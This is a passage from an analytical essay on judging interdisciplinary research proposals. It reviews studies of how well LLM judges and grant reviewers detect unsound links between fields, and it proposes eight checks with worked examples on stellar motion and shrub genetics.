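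These changes in score also affect which ideas a funder would pick. When Ji and colleagues ranked all 600 ideas, a change of style altered 4.6% of the top five and 15.9% of the top 30. Clarity scores moved the most, by 1.19 points on average, which is reasonable because a wordy version may be less clear. The 0.70-point change in feasibility scores is harder to justify, because rewording an idea doesn't make it easier or harder to carry out.

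Some of the movement may also come from accidental changes in content. People who checked a sample of the rewrites found that about 93% kept the scientific substance. The figure was 87.5% for the version that combined grand language with an emphasis on novelty and applications, so about one in eight of those rewrites changed more than the style.

The proposed correction is a second model that reads the idea first and writes a note for the judge. The note names the style, estimates how far it departs from neutral language, and includes an instruction, such as not to reward elaboration. To train the second model, Ji and colleagues gave one copy of a judge an ideal note and another copy the second model's note, then adjusted the second model until the two copies gave similar verdicts.

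With these notes, the average SRR rose to 0.76 and the average AWR to 0.90. The average SBI fell only from 0.57 to 0.50, and it rose for the two larger judges. The notes mainly helped the judges recognise good content, and didn't consistently stop style from affecting their judgments. Asking a judge to allow for style had little effect, with averages of 0.58, 0.55 and 0.57 on the same three measures.

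The notes might work less well on real proposals, whose style may not fit the benchmark's categories. The judges were all open models, which anyone can download, and the leading commercial models might do better or worse.

### Papers with damaged logic

A hollow idea has no support, but a research paper can also have plenty of evidence that doesn't support its claims. *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (Dycke and Gurevych, 2025) tested whether automatic reviewers respond to this mismatch.

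They treat a paper as a chain in which a method produces results, the results support conclusions, and the conclusions support a finding. GPT-4o-mini extracted this chain from 133 accepted papers on AI and language processing, then broke it in one of three places:

- **The finding.** It turned a correlation into a cause, reversed a cause and its effect, or deleted a condition.
- **The conclusion.** It added a result that the experiments hadn't produced. One paper reported a 5% gain in accuracy, and the edited version also claimed "an even greater improvement of 7%".
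- **The result.** It weakened or reversed a result but left the conclusion alone.

This gave 391 damaged papers. Dycke and Gurevych also made 540 harmless versions by changing spelling, layout or grammatical voice, or by adding small language errors. Each automatic reviewer reviewed the original and all the edited versions. A program then measured how the reviews differed in the number of comments related to soundness, the share of positive statements, and the overall score.

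A good reviewer should react more to the damage than to the harmless edits. Neither the 12 systems in the published ranking nor any other system tested did so to a statistically significant degree on any of the three measures. To compare the systems, Dycke and Gurevych calculated

$$z=\frac{|d_{\text{damaged}}-d_{\text{harmless}}|}{\sigma_{\text{harmless}}}$$

where each *d* is the average change in the review and $\sigma_{\text{harmless}}$ is how much the change varies among the harmless versions. The best system reached 0.13, averaged over the three measures. As a check, the researchers created an artificial reviewer that always mentioned the damage and lowered its score. It reached 1.70, so the method can detect a reviewer that notices.

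After a harmless edit, which should have made little difference, the old and new reviews had only 27% to 57% of their combined points in common, depending on the system.

This is good evidence that these systems are unreliable at checking an argument, but the test was demanding. The damaged papers had an average of 2.6 edits each, and a human reviewer might also overlook one exaggerated claim in a full paper. Human checkers judged that about 90% of the edits harmed a paper's soundness, although they often disagreed about individual cases. The models included GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Phi-4, all old by late 2026 standards.

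### Approving too much or rejecting too much

A missing link is a much larger fault than an exaggerated result, and a reader can find it before anyone runs an experiment. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether newer models find serious faults at that stage. The researchers started with 35,209 submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and kept those whose reviewers largely agreed about soundness. A language model then extracted the hypothesis and planned experiments from each, leaving out the results. This produced 1,099 proposals, 641 from papers that reviewers had rated as sound and 458 from papers rated as unsound.

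Twelve models judged each proposal under two prompts. With the standard prompt, each model read descriptions of weak and strong proposals and chose which kind this one was. With the strict prompt, it had to choose "low" unless the plan was clearly rigorous. In the table, the first number in each pair is the share of sound proposals accepted and the second is the share of unsound proposals rejected. *J* is again the sum of the two shares minus 1.

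| Model | Standard prompt | *J* | Strict prompt | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99%, 6% | 0.04 | 25%, 87% | 0.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96%, 26% | 0.22 | 36%, 89% | 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97%, 28% | 0.25 | 66%, 72% | 0.39 |
| GPT-5.4 | 75%, 65% | 0.39 | 0%, 100% | 0.00 |
| Average of all 12 | 92%, 26% | 0.18 | 36%, 80% | 0.16 |

With the standard prompt, the models approved 74% of the unsound proposals on average. The strict prompt cut this to 20%, but the models then also rejected nearly two thirds of the sound ones. The average *J* hardly changed, so the strict prompt mostly made the models harsher, not better at telling sound proposals from unsound ones. It did help Claude Opus 4.6, but it made GPT-5.4 useless as a judge, because GPT-5.4 then rejected every proposal.

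If 25% of proposals are sound, the average model's approval raises the chance that a proposal is sound to only 29% with the standard prompt and to 38% with the strict one.

The labels are imperfect because the ICLR reviewers had seen full papers with results, so Ho and colleagues had 12 machine-learning researchers judge 327 of the proposals from the plans alone. The models still approved 65% of the proposals these researchers had judged unsound.

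The published percentages also make it possible to score the researchers against the original labels. They accepted 69 of the 119 proposals labelled sound and rejected 191 of the 208 labelled unsound, which gives a *J* of 0.50. The best model scored 0.38 on the same proposals. So the researchers did better than the models, although the task is hard for people too. They were also much stricter than the models were under the standard prompt. Only one researcher judged each proposal, so a different group might have done somewhat better or worse.

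The most encouraging result involved a fault closer to a missing link. Ho and colleagues took 100 of the sound proposals and inserted a severe mismatch between the hypothesis and the experiment. GPT-5.4 had approved 77 of the originals but approved only one of the altered versions. This suggests a strong model can spot an experiment that has no bearing on its hypothesis, at least in machine learning. GPT-5.4 clearly rejected only 48% of BullshitBench's nonsense questions, so, like GPT-4o-mini, it seems to do better when asked for a judgment than when asked for an answer.

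The *Viburnum* proposal might be harder to reject than these altered proposals, because it includes a long argument for its link and a judge would also need to know how errors enter Gaia's measurements.

Ho and colleagues also looked for the cause of the leniency. Preference training doesn't seem to explain it in Qwen3.5-35B, which rejected 19.0% of unsound proposals before it was trained to follow instructions and 19.2% afterwards. Larger models were not consistently better at rejecting unsound proposals. Within the same family, the 2-billion-parameter model rejected 31% of them, more than the 35-billion-parameter one. A system that looked up related papers still approved about 66% of the unsound proposals at its most balanced setting.

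GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were among the leading models in early 2026, and developers have released stronger ones since. Leading models became much better at rejecting BullshitBench's nonsense questions during 2026, so they may have become better at judging proposals too. The benchmark can't show whether they did, because it includes no sound cases.

### Ideas that people carried out

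LLM judges also have trouble telling whether an idea has held up in an experiment. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (Li and Chen, 2026) describes a blind test that began with early versions of 26 research ideas. For each idea, the test compared the version that the researchers went on to carry out with an untested rewrite that a language model had produced in one attempt.

The same model wrote up both versions in a fixed format, without results, so the comparison was not between a person's prose and a model's. A newer model then chose the better version on five criteria. It compared each pair in both orders, and a choice counted only if it was the same both times.

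| Criterion | Preferred the researchers' version | Preferred the untested rewrite | Inconsistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 19 | 3 | 4 |
| Excitement | 21 | 4 | 1 |
| Feasibility | 8 | 16 | 2 |
| Effectiveness | 10 | 13 | 3 |
| Overall | 13 | 10 | 3 |

The judge chose the researchers' ideas far more often on novelty and excitement. On feasibility, it chose the untested rewrites twice as often as the researchers' ideas, although having carried out an idea should count most there. The feasibility result could be chance, because there were so few pairs. The rewrites were also about a quarter longer, and LLM judges tend to favour longer text.

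Li and Chen conclude that a judge that sees only the text often can't tell an executed idea from an untested one. This is plausible, but the judge was asked to pick the better idea, not the executed one. An untested rewrite could really be better in some cases, and researchers would have to carry out both versions to find out.

Letting a judge search the literature didn't solve the problem. A second judge extracted each version's claims to novelty and looked for earlier papers that contradicted them. Its preference for the researchers' version on novelty shrank from 19–3 to 13–9. The researchers had made specific claims in crowded fields, so the search found similar work. Some of the rewrites' claims were too general to match any paper, so the judge accepted them.

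This would be a serious weakness in judging cross-field proposals. A search for earlier work on shrub DNA and star positions would find nothing, and the judge could take that as proof of novelty. Li and Chen recommend recording a claim as unsupported, rather than unrefuted, when no literature matches it.

In a smaller pilot, a judge marked down one idea because a paper had already reported its main hypothesis. The judge had this information only because the proposal cited that paper.

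### Scoring real grant applications

A funder might accept some of these errors if a model's scores were about as good as a reviewer's. In the study of 2,267 UK applications, Thelwall, Pride and colleagues (2026) compared the scores of six open models with those of the original reviewers and panel members. To protect the applicants, the models ran on a closed system without internet access. They were given only the vision and approach sections of each application.

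The best model, Gemma 3 27B, scored each application ten times with slightly different prompts. Its average score had a mean rank correlation of 0.26 with the average reviewer score, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same ranking.

| Comparison | Mean rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Model and average of the reviewers | 0.26 |
| Model and one reviewer | 0.19 |
| One reviewer and another | 0.24 |
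| Model and average of the panel members | 0.17 |
| Model and one panel member | 0.14 |
| One panel member and another | 0.38 |

The second and third rows give the fairest comparison because both measure agreement with a single reviewer. By that measure, the model did only slightly worse than another reviewer. It did much worse than the panel, but panel members had the advantage of seeing the reviewers' comments first.

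These correlations are weaker than they sound. Kendall's $\tau$ is a different measure of rank agreement, for which the chance that two rankings put a random pair in the same order is about $(1+\tau)/2$. Gemma's $\tau$ values of 0.15 to 0.22 mean that, given two applications, it would pick the one reviewers preferred 57% to 61% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

An older set of applications gave similar results. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (Thelwall et al., 2026) compared models' scores with reviewers' scores on Swedish medical fellowship proposals from 1994 and found a mean correlation of 0.22. Gemma 3 27B had the highest correlation, 0.33, when it read only titles and summaries, but this fell to 0.24 when it read the full text. The sample was only 142 proposals, but nothing in the result suggests that the model's scores depended on a close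 reading of the methods.

The UK study tested only small and medium-sized models, with at most 32 billion parameters, and the largest current models may agree with reviewers more closely. Closer agreement still wouldn't show that the models check links between fields, because reviewers may also fail to notice when a link is missing. If a model and a reviewer both gave the child-welfare proposal a high score for its mathematics, the correlation would go up even if neither had checked how the mathematics related to child welfare.

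Some funders already use AI to screen applications, without waiting for better evidence. An AI tool rejected half the applications to a cybersecurity research call funded by UK Research and Innovation before any person had read them, which dismayed academics, according to Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026). The Spanish foundation La Caixa also uses language models to identify applications that are unlikely to succeed, but people quickly review the models' choices to catch mistakes.

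The UK correlations give a rough idea of what rejecting half the applications could cost. If two sets of scores follow bell curves and have a correlation of *r*, the share of the reviewers' top half that falls in the model's bottom half is

$$\frac{1}{2}-\frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

With *r* = 0.26, this is about 42%. Nearly a third of even the tenth of applications that reviewers liked best would fall in the model's bottom half. The tool in the cybersecurity call may have been much better than Gemma, or worse. A funder could find out by having people review a random sample of the rejected applications without knowing what the tool had decided.

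## How can an evaluator find a missing link?

A score from a panel or a language model rarely shows whether anyone checked the link between a proposal's fields, but an evaluator can check it directly. A few signs in the text suggest where to look, and several useful tests take only minutes.

### Warning signs

The clearest warning sign is that the fields have no variable in common. In the *Viburnum* proposal, every quantity describes either a plant or a star. But some sound proposals have no common variable either. Researchers who used star-matching software on whale sharks, for example, only needed data of the same form. A short application may also leave out a variable that its author could easily name.

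Another sign is a verb such as "integrate" or "bridge" used in place of a specific relation. "This project integrates rainfall with crop yield" doesn't make a claim that could be wrong, such as "more rain in May raises the yield." The word alone can't separate good proposals from bad ones, because a form of "integrate" appears in all ten of ResearchTown's cross-field proposals, including the three that Yu and colleagues called creative or novel.

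People also write this way because funders ask them to. UKRI, the British funder, ran a £65 million pilot scheme for interdisciplinary research and told applicants to show integration, benefits for each discipline and joint design. In *Evaluation of the Cross Research Council Responsive Mode Pilot Scheme*, Davé, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) scored the strength of such statements in the applications. The scores were much higher by the end of the second round, and they attribute the rise largely to better guidance and a new section of the form on the subject. The research may have become better integrated too, but it is hard to determine that from wording that applicants were coached to use.

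The third sign is that the proposal's only argument for novelty is that the fields have been separate. This is often true, as it was of sharks and star catalogues before the whale shark study. But the researchers also had a reason to combine them, since biologists needed a better way to recognise individual sharks. An evaluator should look for such a reason.

Finally, an evaluator can check whether at least one measure of success would get worse if the link were false. In the crop-breeding proposal, the measures for breeding are genetic diversity, adaptability and yield, and those for the farm sensors are fault tolerance and data exchange rates, so either half could succeed while the other failed. Sound projects also have some separate measures, because an engineer has to check that a sensor works before a breeder relies on it.

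Signs of AI writing are not evidence of a missing link. A sound link stays sound when a chatbot rewrites the paragraph around it, and people can write nonsense without AI, as Alan Sokal did in his hoax paper on quantum gravity.

### Eight tests, starting with the cheapest

1. Write the linking claim in one sentence, with its variables and the relation between them.
2. Delete one field and see what the proposal loses.
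3. Replace that field with an unrelated one and see whether the argument reads equally well.
4. Ask what result would refute the link.
5. Check the claim against the literature of both fields.
6. Put the claim to specialists from both fields together.
7. Question the proposer.
8. Run a small pilot.

For the whale shark study, the sentence might be: "A shark's spots keep their relative positions for years, as stars do, so software that matches triangles of stars can also match photographs of sharks." Someone who knows only one of the fields can see from this what to ask about the other. Evaluators should write the sentence themselves instead of copying one from the proposal. In the 2025 experiments on jargon, people overrated poor explanations less if they had first tried to produce an explanation. An evaluator who can't write the sentence should ask questions before rejecting the proposal,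 because the link may be missing or the evaluator may not know enough.

Deleting a field from a proposal can show whether that field contributes anything. Without its equations, the child-welfare proposal is an ordinary study of social networks, and nothing in it suggests what the equations would have added. But this test can miss a false link, because a false claim makes both fields seem necessary.

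Replacing one field with another can reveal an argument that would fit almost anything. In the proposal on political language, bird surveys could replace white dwarf surveys because they also miss some species more easily than others. This test can give false alarms. Fingerprint software also matches patterns of points, so replacing astronomy with fingerprint analysis in the whale shark study would produce another sensible proposal. Choosing the replacement at random from a long list of fields makes false alarms less likely.

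The planned work must be able to produce a result that would refute the proposed link. The whale shark link would have been refuted if the software had failed to match photographs that people had already matched by eye. If a proposer would respond to every negative result by asking for more data, the project can't test the link.

The evaluator should search the literature for evidence against each assumption behind the link, using each field's own vocabulary. The soot chemist's objection about hydrogen is an example of such evidence. An assumption doesn't pass just because the search finds no evidence against it.

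Specialists can then deal with what the search left open, but they need to meet or at least exchange questions. It helps to ask each specialist to name the facts from their own field that the other half of the proposal relies on. *A Short Guide to Evaluating Interdisciplinary Research* (Lyall, Tait and colleagues, 2011) advises choosing specialists for the breadth of their knowledge of a discipline, and giving at least a third of panel places to people with a successful record in interdisciplinary research.

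Questioning the proposer protects sound ideas that are badly described. In the UKRI pilot, the three assessors of each full application agreed on a joint set of questions before sending them, which reduced the risk of contradictory demands. Applicants and assessors both found this useful. But a language model that wrote a proposal can also produce a fluent answer to almost any question about it, so an evaluator does better to request something checkable, such as the first ten rows of the data table.

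A pilot should be the smallest piece of work that could show that the link is wrong. The whale shark researchers needed only 27 pairs of photographs for their first test.

### Writing style and the motion of stars

ResearchTown's proposal to study writing style with models of stellar motion is a good case for these tests because its link is neither plainly false nor clearly sound. The plan is to collect historical texts from several language families, define a linguistic "velocity", and use it to find "transient phenomena" in language. In astronomy, a transient is something that appears or changes brightness for a limited time, such as a supernova. The proposal doesn't define linguistic "velocity" or "transient phenomena" precisely enough to calculate anything.

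An evaluator can try to supply the definitions. Let style at time *t* be a list of *k* measurements, such as the average sentence length and the share of sentences that contain a question:

$$s(t)=\big(s_1(t),\,s_2(t),\dots,s_k(t)\big)$$

The velocity is then the rate of change:

$$v(t)=\frac{ds}{dt}\approx\frac{s(t+\Delta t)-s(t)}{\Delta t}$$

If the average sentence shrank from 30 words in 1800 to 25 in 1850, that component of the velocity would be −0.1 words per year.

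As written, the proposal borrows little from astronomy beyond the word "velocity". If an evaluator removes astronomy, the texts, the measurements, the rates of change and the search for sudden shifts all remain. Together these are ordinary time-series analysis, which linguists can do without knowing anything about stars. Replacing astronomy with economics doesn't weaken the argument either, because prices also have rates of change.

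Even that word promises too much. A star has a speed, which combines its velocities in three directions:

$$|v|=\sqrt{v_1^2+v_2^2+v_3^2}$$

The three components of a star's velocity are all in kilometres per second, so adding their squares makes sense. For changes in writing style, one component might be in words per year and another in percentage points per year. Measuring sentences in letters instead of words could then change which texts seem to move fastest. A researcher could rescale the measurements to make them comparable, but there are several ways to do so, and astronomy gives no reason to prefer one.

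For astronomy to contribute more, some further law of motion would have to carry over. Models of the Milky Way describe how stars' velocities depend on where the stars are. To borrow this, one could treat each author as a star and the author's style as its position:

$$v_i=u(s_i)+\varepsilon_i$$

Here $v_i$ is the rate at which author *i*'s style changes, $u(s)$ is the typical change for writers whose style is *s*, and $\varepsilon_i$ is whatever the model doesn't explain. The linking claim is now that writers with similar styles tend to change in similar ways.

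This claim is a big improvement because evidence could show it to be wrong. A researcher could estimate *u* from the early and late books of some authors, use it to predict the late books of others, and compare the errors with those of two simpler predictions, that authors don't change and that they all follow the general trend of their time. If *u* does no better than these, the borrowed law has failed.

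Another technique might transfer. Astronomers can often tell the Milky Way's halo stars from its disk stars by their motion, even when both are in the same region. Two schools of writers with similar styles might likewise be moving in different directions. The method would have found something if the groups also differed in a way the analysis hadn't used, such as where the writers lived.

A law of force would be harder to establish, because random error can imitate one. Suppose a style never changes, but each measurement has an independent error $e_t$ with variance $\sigma^2$. The first two apparent changes are $e_2-e_1$ and $e_3-e_2$. They share $e_2$ with opposite signs, so their correlation is

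$$\frac{-\sigma^2}{2\sigma^2}=-\frac{1}{2}$$

An apparent fall therefore tends to follow an apparent rise, as if something were pulling the style back to its old position. A researcher looking for gravity in language might mistake this effect of measurement errors for evidence of it.

The proposal includes a warning that astrophysical models need adapting to language, but no explanation of how to adapt them. An evaluator should probably send it back and ask for the law of motion, because a sound study may be possible.

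### The tests applied to shrubs and stars

The *Viburnum* proposal is much easier to judge.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Write the linking claim | "A marker in plant *i* predicts the position error of star *j*", with no rule for pairing *i* and *j* |
| Delete astronomy | A complete study of plant genetics remains |
| Delete botany | The calibration plan loses its only method, so botany looks essential |
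| Replace *Viburnum* | Tree frogs fit the argument equally well |
| Ask for a refuting result | The proposal contains none |
| Check the literature | Gaia's errors come from the spacecraft, the software and the stars' own properties |
| Ask specialists or the proposer | Nobody could say what belongs in row 12 of the data table |
| Run a pilot | It would stop at the first row |

The third row shows why deletion isn't enough. The false claim makes the shrubs seem necessary, and an evaluator has to check how telescopes work to find out that they aren't.

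An analyst could still force a comparison by pairing plants with stars at random. About 500 of 10,000 markers would then pass the 5% threshold by chance. If the markers were independent, the number would usually fall between about 457 and 543. Neighbouring markers tend to be inherited together, so the number could vary much more, but the average would still be 500.

Two common precautions would expose most of these false positives. Dividing the threshold by the number of markers gives 0.05/10,000 = 0.000005, which keeps the chance of any false positive to about 5% or less. Alternatively, the analyst could test the 500 markers again on a new set of stars, where about 25 would pass by chance.

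The proposal's own permutation test would only check whether the markers are associated with adaptive traits. It would catch many accidental associations, but it could miss others, because related plants tend to share both markers and traits, even if the marker has nothing to do with the trait.

Using the same permutation test on the correlation with star positions would help only partly. With the stricter threshold, it would reject nearly all matches from random pairings. But if the analyst listed both the plants and the stars from south to north, marker frequencies and position errors might both change gradually down the list. Shuffling would destroy that pattern, so the test could give a highly significant result even though the plants had no effect on the telescope. That result would show only that the pattern is unlikely under random pairing, and the analyst would still need a reason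 to pair the data.

### Testing the tests

It would be easy to invent a test that condemns the *Viburnum* proposal, since everyone knows the answer in advance. To find out whether a test works in general, researchers would have to try it on proposals whose status the evaluators don't know:

1. Collect sound pairs of fields from recent research, as the annotators of IDRBench did, but also require evidence that each combination worked.
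2. Make random pairs from the same set of fields, with similar distances between them, and have specialists remove any that turn out to be promising.
3. Have one writer or model turn every pair into a proposal of the same length and format, so that style doesn't give the answer away.
4. Mix the proposals and hide the labels. Assign some evaluators at random to use the test and others to read as they normally would.
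5. Compare the verdicts with the labels, and report the share of sound proposals accepted and the share of unsound ones rejected.

The group without the test is important because a test is useful only if it improves on ordinary reading. Random pairs alone might make the task too easy, so researchers should also include sound proposals with one false assumption inserted. For example, a proposal's software might depend on spots that move from year to year.

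A test needs enough proposals to estimate the rejection rate precisely. If evaluators reject 45 of 50 unsound proposals, their true rejection rate could be anywhere from about 79% to 96%.

Researchers should also validate the tests in combination, because small error rates add up. Suppose each of the eight tests rejects 40% of unsound proposals and 5% of sound ones, and the tests err independently. Requiring a proposal to pass all eight would then reject about 98% of unsound proposals, but also about 34% of sound ones.

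| Rule | Unsound proposals rejected | Sound proposals rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Reject after one failed test | 98% | 34% |
| Reject after two failed tests | 89% | 6% |

These rates are invented, and real tests would overlap, so combining them would help less. But the example shows that evaluators can discard a third of the good ideas if they reject every proposal that fails even one of a series of reasonable tests. It is better to use the quick tests to decide what to examine next.

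### Published rubrics and trials

Nobody seems to have run this kind of validation on a test for missing links. Several groups have published questions for reviewers, but most are about whether a team will work well together. *Short Guide to Reviewing Interdisciplinary Research Proposals*, by Lyall, Bruce and colleagues, gives a checklist from 2007 that covers leadership, skills, budget and contact with users. The most relevant item is whether a proposal specifies why it needs an interdisciplinary approach and which disciplines should take part. The checklist is based on its authors' experience rather than a trial.

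Schölvinck, Uygun-Tunç and colleagues (2024), in *How qualitative criteria can improve the assessment process of interdisciplinary research proposals*, tried their 12-item rubric on a Dutch funding panel. The items include whether the disciplines interact or merely work in parallel, and whether the research questions justify the choice of disciplines. Seven of the 12 panel members used the rubric to reassess four proposals, discussing each for about 12 minutes. These panel members liked the questions as a starting point for discussion but found the list rather long. They also warned that applicants asked about something like handling conflicts in a team would write what they thought the panel wanted to hear.

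All four proposals had already won funding, so the session couldn't show whether the questions catch unsound ones. Schölvinck and colleagues also tested an index of how many fields a proposal cites, how evenly it cites them and how far apart they are. Across 24 funded projects, the proposals' scores had a correlation of 0.75 with the scores of the projects' later publications. The index can therefore help to predict how interdisciplinary a project's publications will be, but not whether their findings will be right. A proposal that cited plant genetics, criminology and astronomy equally would probably score very high, even if its argument didn't connect them.

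The UKRI pilot is the largest trial of joint assessment. Three assessors scored each full application separately, and a panel then discussed it and agreed on a final score. Final scores were generally more spread out than the averages of the assessors' separate scores, so discussion seems to have helped panels distinguish between applications. Most participants thought the process was fair.

However, the panels disagreed mostly about what counts as interdisciplinary, and less often about the science. Panellists from science and engineering also seemed confident about the parts of applications that involved the humanities or social sciences. The evaluators suspect, without direct evidence, that some overestimated how well they understood these parts. Specialists in the same room may therefore not check the link unless somebody asks them to.

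Assessors with experience in both the sciences and the humanities or social sciences gave lower scores in both rounds. Davé and colleagues think these assessors were harder to persuade with claims about integration. If so, they would be good candidates for finding missing links, but they may just be stricter in general. Testing which explanation is right would require them to score proposals whose soundness is already known.

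The pilot also shows that a proposal can integrate disciplines well without having a good method. At one stage, panels judged that 96 applications clearly fitted the scheme's idea of interdisciplinary research. Of these, 38 went no further, and 37 of those had raised concerns about whether the planned approach would achieve its aims. In the early stage of the first round, assessors may even have judged integration by the diversity of the team. The evaluators acknowledge that a final verdict has to wait for the results of the funded projects, some of which will run until 2028.

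| Test | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Writing the linking claim | Indirect, from experiments in which people tried to explain something first |
| Deletion and replacement | Reasoned proposals, apparently without a trial |
| Asking for a refuting result | A reasoned proposal that follows ordinary scientific practice |
| Checking the literature | Individual cases in which published facts supported or contradicted a link |
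| Joint specialists and questions | Two funding rounds, judged largely by participants' opinions |
| A small pilot | Direct evidence about the particular link |

### The cost of rejecting a sound idea

Stricter tests can also reject good proposals. Lyall and colleagues describe a panel for a UK research council on which one of them was the only interdisciplinary expert. She thought a proposal met all the criteria and recommended funding it. The specialists agreed that the work was competent in each of their disciplines but advised rejection because it didn't advance any of those disciplines. They outnumbered her, and the proposal failed.

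Lyall and colleagues warn against this standard in their 2011 guide. They say a project that addresses a practical problem shouldn't also have to produce advances in each discipline it uses. UKRI's pilot, however, asked for benefits to the contributing disciplines, though not equal ones, and applicants found this the hardest requirement to meet.

The requirement makes sense for a scheme meant to change how disciplines work, but it is a poor test of whether a link is sound. About half of the early applications in the first round fell into the lowest band. Panel feedback suggests that many of them applied a tool such as AI to another discipline without integrating the two or benefiting both. Some of these may have been good method transfers that didn't suit the scheme. The whale shark study might not have suited it either, since it isn't obvious what astronomy gained.

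Kargupta and colleagues, whose system looks for ideas in distant fields, argue that evaluating ideas too early can stop people from exploring them. That is a good reason not to apply all eight tests during brainstorming, but a weaker one once somebody asks for money, because by then the proposer has had time to work out what the link is.

How much doubt a funder should tolerate depends on the cost of being wrong. Let *p* be the chance that a link is sound, *B* the net benefit of funding a sound project, and *C* the loss from funding an unsound one. Funding is worthwhile on average if

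$$p>\frac{C}{B+C}$$

Suppose *B* is £1 million and *C* is £500,000. The funder should then want at least a one-in-three chance that the link is sound before awarding a full grant. But if a £5,000 pilot could reliably show whether the link is sound, it would be worth paying for whenever *p* was above 0.5%. An odd idea with a 2% chance of being right would therefore justify a pilot but not a full grant.
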